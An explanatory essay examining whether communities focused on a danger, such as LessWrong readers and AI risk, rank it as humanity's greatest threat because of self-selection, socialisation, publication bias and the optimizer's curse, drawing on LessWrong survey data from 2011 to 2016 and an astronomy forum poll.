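# Do communities focused on a risk rate it as the greatest threat to humanity? The self-selection argument

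## What the argument claims

Critics often remark that people who gather around one danger rate it above every other danger. Climate campaigners, they say, put climate change first, and people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) put AI first. According to the self-selection argument, such agreement deserves less weight because people joined these groups out of concern or interest. Their agreement therefore reflects who joined as well as how good the evidence is. A hundred asteroid watchers agreeing about asteroids is probably weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred unconnected people.

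Many of the dangers in this debate may be existential risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Wohlever Sánchez quotes this definition in *Christianity & Existential Risk* just after explaining the term more simply as a risk of human extinction, and surveys often make the same simplification. The two are not equivalent, because a worldwide tyranny that lasted forever might be existential in Bostrom's sense even if nobody died of it. A pandemic that killed 95% of humanity would not be existential in that sense if the survivors rebuilt.

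In mid-January 2014, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, presented the self-selection argument as a thought experiment. Suppose someone asks several communities what the greatest threat to humanity is. Environmentalists would probably say global warming or pollution. Readers of a left-wing blog might say growing inequality or the exploitation of workers, and Catholic bishops might say abortion or sexual immorality. Bloggers on "human biodiversity", who write about supposed hereditary differences between peoples, would say immigration or genetic decline. On LessWrong, which has many programmers and computer scientists, a good number would say "unfriendly AI", meaning a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human ones.

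These were guesses about what people would say, not survey results. The poster concluded that one of the groups might be right, but did not know which, and so would treat all of their claims with caution.

The poster also saw some good in the bias, because people who believe that their problem matters enormously are likely to work harder on it. A commenter extended this to a rough division of labour, in which many small groups each guard against one disaster, and the belief that they are saving the world keeps them motivated and helps them raise money. This works as long as each group's effort stays in proportion to the real risk, but it becomes a problem when everybody else accepts the group's numbers without checking them. The commenter gave the example of a hypothetical asteroid defence foundation, which would be useful for watching the sky but should not be the only source for the odds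 of an impact.

Another participant wondered whether *déformation professionnelle*, an older French term for the habit of seeing the world through one's own trade, covered the part that community plays. It probably covers only some of it, because the term describes how a job affects the person who holds it, while self-selection concerns who takes the job.

### Majority, comparison, overestimate

Someone who complains that "AI people always think AI is the biggest threat" could mean any of these:

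- Most members of the community rank its risk first (the majority claim).
- Members rank it first more often than outsiders do (the comparison claim).
- Members give the risk too high a probability (the overestimate claim).

None of these claims implies another, though people easily confuse them. If 15% of a forum's readers and 3% of the public name AI, the comparison claim is true and the majority claim is false. If nearly everyone inside and outside the community names nuclear war, the majority claim is true and the comparison claim is false. Members could also all rank a risk first and still underestimate it, for example by putting it at one in a thousand when the true figure is one in a hundred.

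Commenters soon pressed the LessWrong poster to choose between these readings. One objected that there was no consensus to explain, since unfriendly AI had come only third in a recent survey of the site's readers. Another cited a poll from an astronomy forum where asteroids had not come first either. The poster answered that the post had deliberately avoided saying that a majority of LessWrong readers would name AI. The point was that people interested in a subject are more likely than anyone else to consider it the most important subject. The claim can hold even if most computer scientists don't put AI first, as long as they do so more often than other people.

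That comparison claim is the only one the poster defended. The advice to be cautious suggests the overestimate claim, but the poster never gave a probability for any risk or said that anyone else's was too high. The comparison claim also doesn't justify the advice by itself. Members may name their risk more often because they have studied it, in which case outsiders should listen to them more. To justify caution, one has to add that something other than knowledge produces the difference.

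The reply also changed the subject slightly, since the post had predicted what LessWrong readers would say and the reply was about a profession. By the poster's estimate, only about a third of those readers worked with computers. Testing whether professional interest explains the readers' answers would mean comparing programmers with everyone else, whatever they read, while testing the influence of other forum members would mean comparing readers with non-readers in the same profession.

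### What would test each claim

A single survey of members can settle the majority claim if the members who respond hold similar opinions to those who don't. If their opinions differ, the result has nonresponse bias. For example, suppose 30 members of a community of 100 rank AI first. If 60% of those 30 respond (18 people) but only 20% of the other 70 do (14 people), then 18 of the 32 respondents (56%) rank AI first, although only 30% of the community does.

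The comparison claim also needs figures for outsiders. The poster thought the share of LessWrong readers who named AI was very high compared with most communities, but gave no figure for any other community. Some are now available. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory in which people described risks in their own words, and about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,500 adults in Great Britain the same kind of open question in the summer of 2024. Open answers are a good guide to what comes to mind unprompted, but they are hard to compare with a poll in which forum readers tick one disaster on a list. A list reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of, and mentioning AI is not the same as ranking it first. A commenter in the 2014 thread had the same worry, and suspected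 that most people would admit a pandemic was more serious if someone suggested it. A fair test would ask both groups the same question, in the same format, at about the same date.

People can also belong to more than one community, such as Catholics who are leftists, which makes simple comparisons between communities harder to interpret. One participant suggested using this overlap to compare Pope Benedict with Pope Francis. Since both are Catholic, if Francis worries more about inequality, the difference may be explained by his politics but not by his religion. Two popes are a small sample, but the design is sound because it holds one membership fixed and varies the other.

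The claim that members overestimate the risk is by far the hardest to test. A ranking does not reveal a probability, and Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, separates the question of which existential risks are biggest from the question of how likely humanity is to succumb to one. Even a critic who knows members' probabilities needs a more reliable estimate to compare them with, and human extinction has no past frequency to provide one. One substitute is the judgement of superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough to be scored. Their advantage is that they did not choose their careers out of concern for one particular danger, but it is unclear how far their skill extends to events decades away.

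Outsiders may underestimate the risk, so a critic can't assume that the gap comes from members overestimating it. The paper *cognitive biases*, on how people judge global risks, gives reasons to expect such an underestimate. People who have lived through small hazards tend to treat them as the worst that can happen. When a valley is protected against minor floods, for example, its residents build on the flood plain, so the rare major flood does far more damage. Humanity has never been through an extinction event, and on this account people may underestimate the risk of one for that reason. If so, outsiders' error explains some of the gap between their estimates and those of a worried community. This argument relies on an analogy with floods and doesn't establish how large the underestimate is, but it does show that a gap between two groups isn't enough to tell which of them is wrong.

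Overestimates can also arise without self-selection. Suppose a careful person estimates the probabilities of five threats, each with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and a coin toss decides whether each estimate is ten times too high or ten times too low. In 31 cases out of 32, at least one estimate is too high, and the top-ranked threat is given a probability of 1 in 100. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the largest of several noisy estimates to be too high. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applies a model of this kind to rankings of existential threats and finds a median overestimate of more than 50,000 times for the top threat. According to the essay, that figure is highly uncertain, possibly by orders of magnitude either way. It also depends on how widely the estimates are assumed to scatter, so the direction of the error is more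 credible than its size. This slightly complicates the self-selection argument, because proof that a community overestimates its favourite risk would not prove that the community's make-up caused the overestimate.

### What "greatest threat" can mean

Communities may disagree partly because they mean different things by "greatest threat". The phrase can mean the most likely threat, the one with the worst outcome, the one that will arrive soonest, or the one that too few people are working on.

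Suppose two people agree on all the facts. Both think there is a 5% chance this century of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. One ranks threats by likelihood and names the pandemic. The other multiplies the chance of each threat by the deaths it would cause. With a population of eight billion, that gives 40 million expected deaths for the pandemic and 80 million for AI, so the second person names AI. A pollster would record a disagreement and might attribute it to the people each of them associates with.

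One commenter in the thread thought that most of the apparent conflict arose because the groups were naming things that are bad for different people or bad in different ways. Pollution most harms poor people in poor countries. Growing inequality is probable but comparatively mild, while an AI disaster is uncertain but would be total. Someone else pointed out that "humanity" can also mean different things, since one person will think of survival and another of cultural values. That fits the bishops, who presumably do not expect sexual immorality to cause human extinction. Groups may also talk most about whatever has recently become prominent. One participant noted that conservative Christians at the time were arguing about homosexuality, although they believe hell is a far bigger threat.

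Neglect is the reason for focusing on a risk that polls are most likely to miss. One LessWrong reader said they had no idea which group's danger deserved the most attention, and that they chose LessWrong partly because it was the smallest group, so the rest of the world was most likely to ignore its concerns. Someone like that can spend years on AI risk without thinking it the most probable disaster.

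The commenter who blamed the wording expected that clearer wording would still leave factual disputes, such as how likely dangerous AI is and whether God punishes sin.

### Joining first or fearing first

The thought experiment leaves open how members came to hold their opinions. An early objection in the thread was that it reversed cause and effect, since people become environmentalists because they fear global warming. If this selection by belief fully explains the pattern, it is neither surprising nor discreditable that a community ranks the danger it focuses on highly. But agreement within the group then adds little to the opinions its members brought with them, because people who considered the same danger and were not worried never joined.

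Another participant replied that the order is more often the reverse. A person first becomes an environmentalist, through social pressure or a wish for status, and then filters the news until warming looks frightening. The person joins for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk and changes belief afterwards. Joining for a subject, a skill or the company is selection by interest, and the later change of belief is socialisation. The participant admitted having no evidence beyond a couple of acquaintances, and allowed that the two processes reinforce each other. Fear of hell raises the same question, since it could lead someone to become a Christian or develop after they become one. A third person answered that anyone who fears the Christian hell is most of the way to Christianity already. This is a fair point and may hold for other fears too, since being properly afraid of unfriendly AI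 requires first accepting much of the argument that it is a danger.

Pressure to join a community can also differ from pressure after joining. The participant who had blamed status-seeking knew of no social pressure to join LessWrong, unlike the pressure to show environmental sympathies, but expected members who wanted to fit in to face pressure to agree about AI. Asked how many believers had worked out the conclusion for themselves, the participant guessed very few, and doubted that anyone could, because they thought the probability of unfriendly AI rested on prior assumptions and not on data.

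*The first AI probably won't be very smart* expresses doubt that the first human-level AIs would rapidly improve themselves. About fifteen people voted the post down, and one commenter asked them to consider why, as a small test of conformity. The votes are weak evidence of conformity. One reply complained that the post ignored a long existing debate, which is a reason to vote it down regardless of its conclusion. Several other commenters shared some of the doubts, and one said that LessWrong was too enamoured of working on the most important problem in the world. Distinguishing selection from socialisation requires a record of what people believed before they joined, and nobody in the thread had one.

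## How self-selection can raise a community's estimate

Even without such a record, we can work out how each process would affect a community's numbers. The processes would produce different patterns, so a survey with the right questions can rule some of them out.

### Selection by belief

Suppose everyone in an invented population has an opinion about the probability of some risk, and the median opinion is 0.1%. Opinions about small probabilities usually differ by multiples, so a log10 scale suits them. Each step up this scale multiplies the probability by ten, so 0.1% is −3, 1% is −2 and 10% is −1. If the opinions form a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on −3, with a standard deviation of one step, about two-thirds of people put the risk between 0.01% and 1%.

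Suppose that only people who put the risk above 1% join the community that works on it. That threshold is one standard deviation above the centre, so 16% of the population join. Half of the community, or 8% of the population, give a higher estimate than the community's median. The median is therefore 1.41 standard deviations above the centre, at −1.59, which is a probability of about 2.6%. This is 26 times the population's median, even though the community's members have no extra information.

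The effect depends on how high someone's estimate of the risk must be before they join. With a minimum of 10%, the members' median would be about 19%, but with a minimum of 0.01% it would be only 0.16%, because 84% of the population would join. The real minimum may sometimes be low. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a critical blog post, quotes one writer for whom even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough. Another thinks the future could hold so many people that a tiny reduction in the risk would do more good, in expectation, than helping people today. Someone persuaded by the second argument could join with almost any estimate, and selection by belief would then have little effect.

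Real communities have no sharp cutoff for joining. If each tenfold increase in a person's estimate only doubles their chance of joining, the bell curve of members' estimates keeps its width but moves up by 0.69 of a tenfold step, or a factor of about five.

The members may still be right, but the same community, with the same median estimate, would have formed whether the true risk were 3% or one in a million.

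Selection by belief predicts that newcomers already have high estimates when they arrive and that long-standing members are no more worried than newcomers. If people join only when their estimate is above a clear threshold, hardly any members will have low estimates. Members' estimates for other risks may be similar to those of people outside the community.

The research project AI Impacts looked for this effect in forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. According to its *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter AI research, and the most optimistic of those are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. In a collection of public predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside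 AGI. AI researchers also expected it earlier than people outside the field, though the samples for that comparison were small and ambiguous. Someone can expect AI soon without thinking it dangerous, but the selection works the same way.

AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could explain the gaps instead, and suggests that the gap between two groups is probably the most that selection could have contributed. That is reasonable if expertise has no effect or makes people expect AI sooner. But if studying AGI makes people expect it ten years later, a twenty-year gap would mean that selection contributed thirty years.

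Self-selection also widens the gap by leaving the outsiders less worried as a group. AI Impacts thinks this effect is small when the outsiders greatly outnumber the members, and it is small in the invented population. Removing the members lowers the outsiders' median only from 0.1% to 0.063%, while the members' median is 26 times the original population's median.

Selection by belief can also happen gradually, as people hear more of the case for a claim. Philip Trammell, quoted by Noosphere89 (2025) in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, describes how people who find the first arguments weak stop listening, so only those who were persuaded hear the later ones. Suppose a case has five steps, and each step convinces 80% of the people who hear it, whatever they thought of the others. Of 1,000 people, 410 reach the last step and 328 accept it, so four-fifths of those who heard the whole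 case believe it. If all 1,000 heard every step, only about a third would accept them all. Each sceptic left over a step that most people find convincing, so believers can feel that every objection has been answered.

### Selection by interest

People also join communities because they like programming, telescopes, or the other members. In a second illustration, the invented population is the same, but the 1% who are most interested in the subject join, whatever they believe about the risk. On average, their interest is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The shift in their average belief is 2.67 times the correlation between interest and belief. If the correlation is 0.3, the average estimate on the log scale rises by 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.8 of a step, a factor of about six. If the correlation is zero, the average doesn't change.

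So interest in a subject biases a community's estimate only if it is correlated with belief beforehand or changes belief afterwards. For example, the number of programmers on LessWrong can explain why its readers worry about AI only if programmers were more worried than other people to begin with, or became so through their work or the forum.

If the correlation is positive, smaller and more devoted communities have average estimates further above the population's. At a correlation of 0.3, the average estimate among the most interested tenth of people is 3.4 times the population's, and among the most interested thousandth it is ten times the population's.

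The correlation could just as well be negative, because people who like a technology may be drawn to it partly because it doesn't frighten them. With a correlation of −0.3, the average estimate among the most interested 1% would be about one-sixth of the population's. Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does. That fits a negative correlation, but the same experts rate medical X-rays and radon gas as riskier than the public does. Fondness for the subject would presumably have lowered those estimates too, so knowledge probably explains at least part of the difference.

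Members disagree much more when they join out of interest in the risk than when only people whose estimates exceed a threshold can join. In the second illustration, about a fifth of members still put the risk below 0.1% and more than half put it below 1%, whereas nobody in the first illustration gives an estimate that low. A survey that finds many unworried members is therefore evidence against strict selection by belief, but it is compatible with a weaker version in which worry only makes people more likely to join.

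### Selection of pessimists

Some communities may attract people who are pessimistic about every risk. Suppose outsiders put the risk from AI at 0.1%, from pandemics at 0.2% and from nuclear war at 0.3%, while members of an AI safety group put each risk ten times higher, at 1%, 2% and 3%. If the outsiders are right, the members overestimate AI risk tenfold, but they still rank it last of the three.

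General pessimism can therefore explain why a group's estimates are high, but not why it ranks its own subject first. To separate general pessimism from concern specific to a field, researchers have to ask specialists about risks outside their field too. If AI specialists' estimates are 20 times as high as outsiders' for AI and ten times as high for everything else, only a factor of two is particular to AI. The 2022 forecasting tournament allows this comparison because its specialists also answered questions outside their own fields.

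### Changes after joining

Socialisation can produce a large gap even if the people who join are typical at first. Suppose new members put a risk at 0.1%, like everyone else, and hearing the community's arguments and spending time with its members doubles their estimates every year. After five years their estimates will be 3.2%, which is higher than the median of the community that only admitted people above 1%. In this case, only long-standing members differ from outsiders.

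But members might also become more worried because the arguments are good. An outsider who sees estimates rise after people join can infer that something in the community changed their minds, and that it might have been evidence. It would help to know whether members also lower their estimates when they learn something reassuring.

A community's average estimate of a risk can rise without anyone changing their mind. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argues that when a group goes through a shock or a bitter argument, the most sceptical members are usually the first to leave, and the group loses their moderating influence. If five members put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, their median is 5%. Once the two least worried leave, it is 10%. Yudkowsky describes a similar shift on a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to improve human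 beings through technology. A few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them left, and the list moved well to the left. The essay offers this anecdote but no measurements. Still, a group's average estimate rises whenever the people who leave are less convinced of the risk than those who stay.

Selective exit and socialisation both make long-standing members more worried than recent ones, so they can't be distinguished in a single survey. Telling them apart requires a study that follows the same people over time, including those who leave.

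A working paper by Ott and Weisenfeld shows how hard it is to separate self-selection from socialisation. They asked students about the risks of renewable energy, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and information technology. They used choice of subject as a measure of self-selection and progress through the degree as a measure of socialisation. On most of their measures, advanced students perceived lower risks than beginners. This suggests that training can make people less worried, but worried students may also have dropped out, or the advanced students may have started with different views. Students in every area of study rated genetic engineering the riskiest of the four and renewable energy the least risky, so neither process changed the top or bottom of the ranking.

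Status and funding can strengthen socialisation. If donors pay for work on a danger because they think it is large, someone who concludes that it is small may lose their salary. This can raise the community's estimate even if nobody lies, because members may examine reassuring arguments more closely than alarming ones, and those who decide the danger is small may stop applying for grants and not be counted in the next survey. If rewards have this effect, people should give higher estimates in public than anonymously, and members whose income depends on the risk should be more worried than equally knowledgeable people whose income doesn't.

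There is little evidence that such rewards affect estimates of existential risk. A post about *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, reports that its writers did not get a warm welcome from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It also reports that many effective altruists who read the draft judged it on its arguments and improved it. This is one group's experience of criticizing the field, and it doesn't show whether anyone changed an estimate to please a funder. Incentives could also lower estimates. A company that sells a technology has an interest in low estimates of its risk, and an academic who gives a high probability of extinction may look foolish to colleagues.

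### Who states a number

Most people never state a probability of human extinction. Those who do are likely to consider the question important, which usually means they think the risk is considerable. Suppose 1,000 scholars have thought about a danger, and 100 of them put the chance of extinction from it at 10% while the other 900 put it at 0.1%. If half of the worried scholars publish their estimate and 1% of the others do, readers will find 50 high numbers and nine low ones. The median published estimate will be 10%, although the median scholar believes 0.1% and nobody has joined a community or changed their mind.

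AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, first published in 2015, describes several ways this could happen with forecasts of human-level AI. Someone who expects it in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book. People are also more likely to state a belief if they think others don't share it. The page's example is that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. This last tendency should produce too many very late predictions as well as very early ones. For risk estimates, it would presumably lead confident sceptics to speak up, as well as people who expect disaster.

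The way people collect predictions can add to the problem. Suppose ten writers are each working on a book about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and someone compiling forecasts will record their predictions. The rest have no reason to bring it up. AI Impacts found a real case in the data it was using. A group had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The collection recorded the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other two, so the figure would have been about 70 years almost regardless of what the group as a whole thought.

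AI Impacts expects surveys to be less affected by these biases. People usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and anonymity prevents them from promoting a view under their own name. It compared surveys with volunteered statements and very roughly estimated that the median date for human-level AI was less than a decade earlier in the statements. That gap is smaller than the two-decade gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers, so in this case who joined the field may have affected the predictions more than who chose to speak up.

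The estimates that members of a group volunteer may differ from the ones they give when somebody asks all of them. A good survey can remove that difference, but it can't undo selection into the group. Even if every AI safety researcher answers a questionnaire, the results will accurately describe only the opinions of people who chose to become AI safety researchers.

### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse, which inflates the top estimate in a ranking, can affect someone who has never met anyone else interested in existential risk. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* simulates one such person.

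The simulated person looks at 100 threats whose true probabilities follow a power law. The smallest probability is 1 in 10 million, and for every tenfold increase in probability, there are a tenth as many threats at least that probable. The person misjudges each threat by a random factor that is as likely to be too low as too high. These errors have a standard deviation of 2 on the log10 scale, so about a third of the estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 100. The person then picks the threat with the highest estimate. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate for that threat was about 60,000-fold. In one run, the person gave the chosen threat a probability of 6.64%, when its true probability was 0.00002%.

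A rough calculation explains most of this. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of two steps, that is five steps, or an overestimate by a factor of 100,000. Nine threats in ten lie within a factor of ten of the minimum, so the true differences between threats reduce this only a little, and the person's ranking mostly reflects their own errors.

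The result depends heavily on the number of threats and the standard deviation of the errors. With only ten threats, the overestimate falls to around 1,000-fold, and each extra step in the standard deviation multiplies it by about 100. Even if a general bias also makes the person underestimate every threat by an average factor of 1,000, they still overestimate the top one about tenfold.

Differences in uncertainty can also reverse a ranking. The model's author, who writes as titotal, divided the 100 threats into 50 "grounded" ones, with a standard deviation of one step, and 50 "speculative" ones, with a standard deviation of two steps. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, although the grounded threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. This matters for comparing AI with asteroids, because AI catastrophes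 can't be counted the way astronomers count asteroids.

Critics in the comments mostly objected to the model's inputs. One argued that the choice of parameters fully explains the result, because the true probabilities lie too close together, between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, while the errors cover eight orders of magnitude. Titotal reran the model with more widely spread threats and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. That is far less than 60,000-fold, but a 100-fold overestimate would still turn a true risk of 1 in 10,000 into an estimate of 1%.

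Another commenter's complaint that the model leaves out highly probable threats by assumption seems right. With the default settings, the chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more is about 1 in 1,000. An estimate of 1% is therefore almost certainly wrong in the simulation, but that is a result of how titotal built it. Using a power law also gives little reason to think the real world is like this, as titotal partly concedes. Power laws describe variation within one kind of danger, such as the sizes of earthquakes or the deaths in wars, but the model applies them across different kinds.

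The same commenter pointed out that the simulated person never learns anything after making the first estimate, whereas real researchers can revise their opinions as evidence comes in. The commenter also thought that several people had recognised the danger from AI independently, often before anyone had ranked it against other threats. Titotal doubts that debate can correct errors of this size, because nobody can run an experiment that measures the probability of extinction.

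A third objection is that deciding how far to correct a surprisingly high estimate requires some idea of the typical value. Charities that help the poorest people have a track record, so a claim that a new one is a thousand times better than the rest deserves suspicion. It is not clear what the comparable record would be for threats to humanity, and the power law is essentially a guess at one.

The curse and self-selection can also work together. Suppose people rank the threats for themselves and then join the community that works on the one they ranked highest. Each community will then be made up of people who happened to overestimate the threat it works on. Specialists in asteroids or AI will therefore overestimate the danger from their own subject, even though everyone has reasoned honestly. Their choices may still be sensible. One commenter observed that when all the threats are equally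 uncertain, working on the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, although that estimate is probably much too high.

The curse alone doesn't explain why different groups agree. When titotal runs the model repeatedly, a different threat usually comes top each time, whereas AI, nuclear war and pandemics keep appearing near the top of real rankings. Either those dangers really are greater than the others, or the people ranking them share the same errors. Titotal favours shared errors and suggests that early writers on AI risk passed theirs on to effective altruists, who then influenced everybody else. That explanation again relies on selection and socialisation, and the simulation contains only one person, so it provides no evidence for either process.

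## LessWrong readers and an astronomy forum

LessWrong has repeatedly surveyed its readers since 2009. In late 2012, 1,195 people took the survey. One question was which of eight disasters was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 272 votes (23%), followed by environmental collapse with 171 (14.5%), unfriendly AI with 160 (13.5%) and nuclear war with 155 (13.1%). Economic or political collapse got 137 votes, a natural pandemic 99, nanotechnology 49 and an asteroid 43. The two kinds of pandemic together got 371, more than twice as many as any other disaster.

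A commenter cited these figures against the thought experiment. They refute the majority claim for respondents, more than six in seven of whom did not name AI. Nonresponse bias is possible, however. About half of the respondents were lurkers, who read the site without ever commenting, and the organiser knew people whose lives revolved around the community but who had not taken part. If committed members worry more about AI than casual readers do, the survey understates their concern. But even if all 160 people who named AI were among the 622 respondents who had written at least one comment, they would make up only 26% of that group.

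Commenters had argued about what such numbers can prove a year earlier, after a similar result. According to *2011 Survey Results*, 180 of 1,090 respondents (16.5%) named AI and 194 (17.8%) named an engineered pandemic. One commenter thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nearly two-fifths of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays for the site, and most of those readers had apparently still not put AI first. Another commenter replied that if 83.5% had named AI, people would probably have called it groupthink.

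That reply identifies a real problem, because a criticism is worth very little if every possible result would confirm it. If a high share would have been evidence of groupthink, a low share has to be evidence against it. One participant who had expected LessWrong readers to overestimate the danger from AI became less confident of this after seeing the results, but still thought an overestimate more likely than an underestimate.

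### The same question from 2011 to 2016

LessWrong's organisers asked readers the question again in 2013, 2014 and 2016. The published percentages aren't quite comparable, because those up to 2014 are shares of everyone who took the survey, while those for 2016 exclude people who skipped the question. So the table below gives each disaster's share of the people who chose one of the eight listed disasters.

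| Year | People choosing a listed disaster | Engineered pandemic | Unfriendly AI | Nuclear war | Environmental collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 985 | 19.7% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 14.7% |
| 2012 | 1,086 | 25.0% | 14.7% | 14.3% | 15.7% |
| 2013 | 1,510 | 24.8% | 15.4% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 2014 | 1,386 | 22.4% | 17.6% | 17.2% | 15.7% |
| 2016 | 1,542 | 23.0% | 17.6% | 21.1% | 16.3% |

AI never came first in these five surveys. It ranked second in 2011 and 2014 and third in the other years, and its share stayed between 14.7% and 18.3%. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports a rise of one percentage point for AI since 2014, but the rise disappears when people who skipped the question are excluded from both years' figures.

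Nuclear war changed more, rising from 13.9% in 2013 to 21.1% in 2016. The 2016 analysis lists new respondents and world events as possible explanations but doesn't favor either. New respondents are a plausible explanation because the 2016 survey also reached readers of related sites and drew 3,083 people, about twice as many as in 2014. But nearly half the increase had happened by 2014, when the survey was about the same size as in 2013. Russia annexed Crimea between those two surveys, so world events probably explain some of the increase.

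High turnover makes even small changes hard to interpret. Only about 40% of 2013 respondents said they had taken an earlier survey, so the results could easily shift between two years without anyone changing their mind. The best evidence would come from people who responded in both years. The organiser of the more recent surveys has kept a personal key in the questionnaire that sometimes makes it possible to compare a person's answers over time.

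All five surveys predate ChatGPT by at least six years, so they can't show whether AI has come first since then. Later surveys were much smaller, with about 300 people in 2017, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023. In 2023, 15.6% of those who gave a profession worked or studied in AI, compared with 2.8% of respondents in 2014. If every additional AI specialist named AI and replaced somebody who didn't, AI's share would rise by about 13 points. That would put AI first without any reader changing their mind, but it wouldn't give AI a majority.

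### Programmers and other readers

The poster replied that AI's share was still high by most communities' standards, but quoted 14.5%, the figure for environmental collapse, instead of AI's 13.5%. The only comparison figures in the thread came from the astronomy forum.

Another participant used the survey's question about profession to check the poster's claim about computer scientists. Among readers who worked in practical computing, academic computer science or AI, 14.4% named AI and 23.7% named an engineered pandemic.

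These shares are very close to those for the whole site. If the participant used the 2012 data, the computing group had 455 people, about 66 of whom named AI. Of the other 730 or so readers, 94 or 95 named it, which is 13%. A gap of one or two points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. The computing group was also slightly more likely than other readers to name an engineered pandemic, which has no particular connection with computers. Perhaps fewer people in the computing group skipped the question.

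Among LessWrong readers, there is no sign that working with computers makes people rate AI as the greatest threat. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the self-selection argument, in which programmers worry about AI because it is close to their own work. It doesn't settle whether programmers in general worry about AI more than other people do. A lawyer or physicist who reads LessWrong may already be unusually interested in AI, while a programmer may have come for the discussions of programming. If so, a difference that exists in the general population would shrink or vanish among the site's readers.

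The computing group also combines people with different jobs. Only 39 respondents worked in AI, compared with 344 in practical computing, so the AI specialists could have answered quite differently from the others without changing the total much. If half of the 39 had named AI, they would account for only about 20 of the 66.

### Asteroids on an astronomy forum

In the astronomy forum's poll about the greatest danger of the 21st century, 19.8% chose nuclear war, 10% resource depletion, 8.4% an asteroid and 4.5% AI. Another 9.4% said there was no threat. The remaining options ranged from overpopulation (5.5%) to "simulation shutdown" (3.9%), the idea that the world is a computer simulation that someone might turn off.

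This poll is further evidence against the majority claim, since fewer than one in ten astronomy enthusiasts named asteroids, the danger closest to their hobby. But the commenter who cited it against the post overlooked that it supports the comparison claim. Astronomy forum members were more than twice as likely as LessWrong readers to name asteroids (8.4% versus 3.6%), and LessWrong readers were three times as likely as forum members to name AI (13.5% versus 4.5%).

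The two polls offered different options, which affects every percentage, but comparing the ratio of AI votes to asteroid votes partly avoids this problem. That ratio was 3.7 on LessWrong and about 0.5 on the astronomy forum. Extra options such as overpopulation could produce a difference that large only if they took votes mainly from one of the two dangers.

The wording of the questions could explain part of the difference. An asteroid that destroys a city might count as a great danger, but it would not kill 90% of humanity, so LessWrong readers had less reason to choose asteroids. It is less obvious why the wording would favour AI so strongly over asteroids.

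The commenter did not name the forum or give a date, a link, the exact wording or the number of voters. If each person had one vote, there must have been more than about 330 voters, because two of the options got 2.4% and 2.6%, and a gap that small is impossible with fewer. In a random sample of that size, the difference between the two communities on asteroids would probably not be due to chance. But nobody knows how the forum's members came to vote, and the option "simulation shutdown" suggests that whoever wrote the list already knew the literature on existential risk.

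The comparison claim is therefore probably true of these two communities, but it rests on one well-documented survey and one unsourced poll. Neither measures what specialists believe. Most members of an astronomy forum, for example, are presumably not asteroid specialists.

### The deadline and the death toll

The LessWrong question was which catastrophe was most likely before 2100, so readers could consider AI the greatest danger and still truthfully choose something else. Suppose someone puts the chance of a sufficiently deadly pandemic at 5% before 2100 and 1% afterwards, and the chance of an equally deadly AI disaster at 3% before 2100 and 20% afterwards. This person thinks AI is almost four times as dangerous in the long run, but should choose the pandemic.

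Many readers did expect the relevant technology to arrive late. The 2011 survey asked about the Singularity, a radical transformation of the world usually attributed to superhuman AI. Respondents gave the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of having happened, assuming it happens at all. The median answer was 2080, and a quarter of the people who gave a year said 2150 or later. One person discussing the results pointed out that someone who doubts AI will reach that level before 2100 has no reason to name it. Another had answered 2350 but thought the Singularity would probably never happen.

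The question also asked only about likelihood, so respondents had to ignore how bad each disaster would be beyond the 90% threshold.

The ranking of risks can depend on the death toll used as the threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Participants estimated the probability that each kind of disaster would reach a given death toll before 2100. Their median estimates for an engineered pandemic were 30% for at least a million deaths, 10% for at least a billion and 2% for human extinction. For superintelligent AI, they were 10%, 5% and 5%. By these medians, the pandemic was more likely than AI to kill a million or a billion people, but less likely to cause extinction.

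LessWrong's threshold of 90% of humanity lies between a billion deaths and extinction, in the range where the conference participants' ranking reversed. LessWrong readers might therefore have ranked AI higher if they had been asked about extinction, even with the same deadline. But the conference participants had chosen to attend a meeting about global catastrophes, so their estimates show how much the threshold can matter, not which danger is greater.

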